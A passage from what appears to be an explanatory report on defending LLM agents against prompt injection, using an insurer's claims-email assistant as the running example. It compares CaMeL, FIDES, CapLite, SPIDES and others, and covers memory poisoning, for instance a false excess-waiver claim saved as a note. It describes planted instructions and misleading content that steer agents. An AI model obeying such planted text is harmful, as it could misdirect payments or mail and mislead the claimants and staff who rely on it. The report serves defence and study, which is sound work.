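6. The program checks the labels. Trusted data determined the decision to send and the address, and the claimant may read everything in the draft, so the email goes out.

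The planted request reaches only the reading model, which can't send anything. But the request could still make that model report a price of $9,000 instead of $900 or write a misleading reply, so the insurer has to compare prices with its own data and pass disputed claims to a person.

### CaMeL and FIDES

The two best-known systems of this kind appeared in 2025. In Google DeepMind's CaMeL, the planning model writes the whole plan as a short program before any outside data arrives. CaMeL then runs this program itself, tracks the sources and permitted readers of every value, and applies a written policy to each tool call (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

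FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. It hides data from the planning model only when showing the data would make the model's context less trusted or more confidential. The planning model can retrieve hidden text, but its context then takes on that text's labels, which restricts what it can do for the rest of the task.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings. They paired the tasks with planted instructions to measure security, and ran them without attacks to measure usefulness. The attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent with no label checks, and none succeeded against FIDES with the checks on. The benchmark's automatic scoring had counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and judged that they were not real. The table shows the share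 of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Splitting the work recovered much of the performance lost to the checks in three of the settings. It reduced performance in travel, because the rules already permitted most of those tasks and GPT-4o handled the hidden data badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

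### What later tests found

Other researchers have since rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo, and their results vary with the model. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5, without attacks, and it completed 49.

The largest comparison matters most to the insurer because it used open-weight models. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested several defences on 15 of them, most with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but some models couldn't write programs that ran. One model failed to produce a working program in 68% of attempts.

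Three other defences in that comparison had the agent's own model write the security rules, such as a policy or a list of constraints, and they let attacks through on 11 to 14 of the 15 models. Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, uses fixed code to derive its rules from the tool definitions. Before the agent reads any outside data, CapLite determines which changes the agent may make, and it allows a change only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other target. The insurer should likewise have people write the rules and approve them in the same way as any other component.

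In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) extended the FIDES approach to agents that use a web browser. They built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, and ran five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The test was unusually strict because it let the attacker choose the output of any model that had seen untrusted text.

| System and test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
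|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, in *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| CaMeL, by Nikolaou and colleagues | Not tested | 51% |
| No defence, by Xu and colleagues | 2,322 of 13,935 | 59% |
| CaMeL, by Xu and colleagues | 20 of 13,935 | 25% |
| CapLite, by Xu and colleagues | 0 of 13,935 | 28% |
| SPIDES, by Zverev and colleagues | None | 67–86% |

Only the three rows from Xu and colleagues are directly comparable, because the other tests used different models or tasks. SPIDES could also ask for approval from a simulated user who never made a mistake.

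*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents another successor, Randori. It completed about twice as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about the order of steps, such as requiring a person's approval before a later step. CaMeL can't easily express such rules because it checks single calls. The insurer could use one to require a claims handler's decision before any email that promises a payment.

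### What the protection costs

CaMeL uses more computation than an undefended agent because its planning model has to write, and often repair, a program. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence. In Xu and colleagues' test, CaMeL averaged about 94,000 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent and 17,000 for CapLite.

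The delay can be larger. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that CaMeL averaged 81.7 seconds on a sample of 200 AgentDojo cases, against 6.3 seconds with no defence and 10.3 with ToolFence. An extra minute or so would matter to a customer waiting in a live chat, though hardly for an email about a claim.

### Where the split protects less

These systems work best when each tool has one clear purpose. A rule for "send email" can be based on the recipient, but a rule for "click here" has much less information to use, because a click might close a window or delete an account.

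*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model has to write a plan with branches for everything that might appear. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the CaMeL version completed 28% of 109 tasks on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it sends the full history back to the planning model at every step.

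The fixed plan stopped planted text from adding new actions. But a misleading screen could still make the reading model report something false and so send the agent down the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. The researchers tried two ways of cross-checking the model's reports, and attacks got past both. They had left out the data policies that CaMeL and FIDES normally apply, because these are hard to write for clicks.

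*INFUSE* (2026) adapted a CaMeL-style control to agents that type commands into a shell, the text interface of an operating system, and found no measurable reduction in attacks. The result applies only to that adaptation. The control probably made no measurable difference because one shell command can do almost anything, so a rule about the shell as a whole controls very little. A CaMeL-style control suits the insurer's assistant much better because the assistant has only two tools, one to read email and one to send it.

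### When a label is missing

Labels sometimes go missing because a tool doesn't supply them or a program loses them. The safest default is to treat unlabelled data as untrusted and closed to outside readers. CaMeLoT likewise treats a value as untrusted if it can't establish the value's origin from the plan.

SPIDES treats every website as untrusted unless the user has listed it as trusted, but on a listed site, unlabelled content counts as trusted and public. If the site's operator forgot to label customer reviews, text written by strangers would therefore count as trusted. This default saves operators work, but the insurer shouldn't copy it.

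Suppose a claimant's email asks the insurer to send a copy of its reply to a new solicitor and gives an address. The request may be genuine, but the address appears only in an untrusted email. The assistant has three options:

- **Do the harmless part.** It can look up the policy wording, write the reply and send it to the claimant alone. Nobody has to wait for the rest.
- **Ask a person.** A claims handler can phone the claimant on the number already on file and add the solicitor to the claim. CapLite also asks the user when a recipient appears only in a tool's result.
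- **Stop.** If nobody is available to answer, the assistant doesn't send the copy.

A system can also rule out some actions entirely. SPIDES always blocks tools that run arbitrary code in the browser, because nobody can predict their effects.

An attacker may try to influence the question put to the handler, so the controlling program should write it, not a model that has read the email. The question should show the exact address, its source and the files that would be sent there. If the handler refuses, the planning model should receive a plain notice so that it can continue with the rest of the task, as FIDES allows.

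Engineers also have to test the labelling. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports unexpected behaviour in the way CaMeL's program passed labels along. The insurer can run a document labelled untrusted through the assistant and check that every summary and draft made from it keeps the label.

### Lost usefulness, constant questions and spreading labels

These systems fail at many ordinary tasks, but Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is lopsided, because it gives the protected agent no human help and lets the unprotected one take any action without asking. Many real products require approval before each consequential action. In the researchers' test with the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent held to that standard completed only 24% of AgentDojo tasks without asking a person, compared with 50% for FIDES.

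Some of the loss is unavoidable, because a user may ask the agent to do whatever a document says. Costa and colleagues found that the right actions depended on the data in 5% of workspace tasks but about 43% of banking and Slack tasks. Because its replies mostly follow a fixed pattern, the insurer should lose less than an organisation whose staff tell an agent to "deal with this email".

The number of questions is a more serious concern, because people approve them without reading when they see too many. SPIDES averaged 1.84 approvals per completed task. At that rate, 200 claims a day would produce 368 questions, or about three hours of work at 30 seconds each.

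Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on FIDES and reduced the number of approvals by giving the planning model the rules, so that it could plan around them. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across the benchmark and completed 73% of tasks, while FIDES needed 37 and completed 76%. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document once. If a trusted colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. But vouching for a whole document also approves any sentence the reader missed, so it suits short documents from known people better than a claimant's 30-page attachment.

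The third objection is that untrusted labels spread until they cover everything. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that hiding data behind names limits this but substantially increases running time. Labelling each field separately also helps, because an authenticated sender's address can stay trusted even if the body of the email isn't.

FIDES's design also allows the reading model's answer to be limited to a yes or no, or to a choice from a short list, although Costa and colleagues didn't include this in their main tests. Such an answer has no room for a new instruction, so a policy can let the planning model see and use it. An attacker may still be able to turn a "no" into a "yes". The insurer could accept that risk when the answer selects a department, but not when the answer determines whether it pays.

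### Memory as new material

Some assistants save notes for later conversations, so a sentence planted in an email can remain in the notes after the email is gone. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that agents usually retrieve notes by similarity to the current subject, without checking whether the source is trustworthy.

Suppose the insurer adds such a memory. In March a claimant falsely says in an email that a handler has agreed to waive the excess, the part of a loss that the customer pays. If the assistant saves the statement as a fact, it may work out a payment in June without deducting the excess, and the handler reading its draft won't see the March email.

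A scanner probably wouldn't object to the sentence, because it contains no instruction and resembles many honest ones. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) studies entries of this kind, which pass content screening unflagged. The insurer should therefore put new notes through a form of quarantine:

1. **Label each note by the channel it came from.** In *Utility Under Attack*, emails, web pages and tool results count as untrusted, and a program can lower a note's trust but never raise it above its own level. The label says nothing about whether the note is true.
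2. **Keep the label on anything derived from the note.** *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that a system which judges trust by content can give a confident falsehood a high score. It proposes using the lower of two scores, one for the content and one for the origin.
3. **Record claims as claims.** The note should read "On 4 March the claimant wrote that a handler had waived the excess." In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a memory that stored outsiders' statements this way never repeated a planted one as fact in 42 trials.
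4. **Have a person confirm a note before an action relies on it.** In *PerMIT* (2026), the system shows the user the exact text and, if the user accepts it, saves a new trusted copy. The original stays untrusted.
5. **Keep a history.** *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records which agent created each note, how it arrived, how trusted that agent was and every later change, so staff can find everything from a bad source.

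A signature can protect notes from tampering in storage. *SMSR* (2026) signs each note when the system saves it and retrieves only notes with a valid signature. This stops an intruder from adding a note directly to the database, but it doesn't stop a false statement that arrives by email.

When the assistant retrieves the March note in June, it can't use the note to change the payment because the note is labelled untrusted. The assistant asks a claims handler, who finds no waiver in the claim file and rejects the note. The insurer deducts the excess, and the original note stays in memory as a record of what the claimant wrote.
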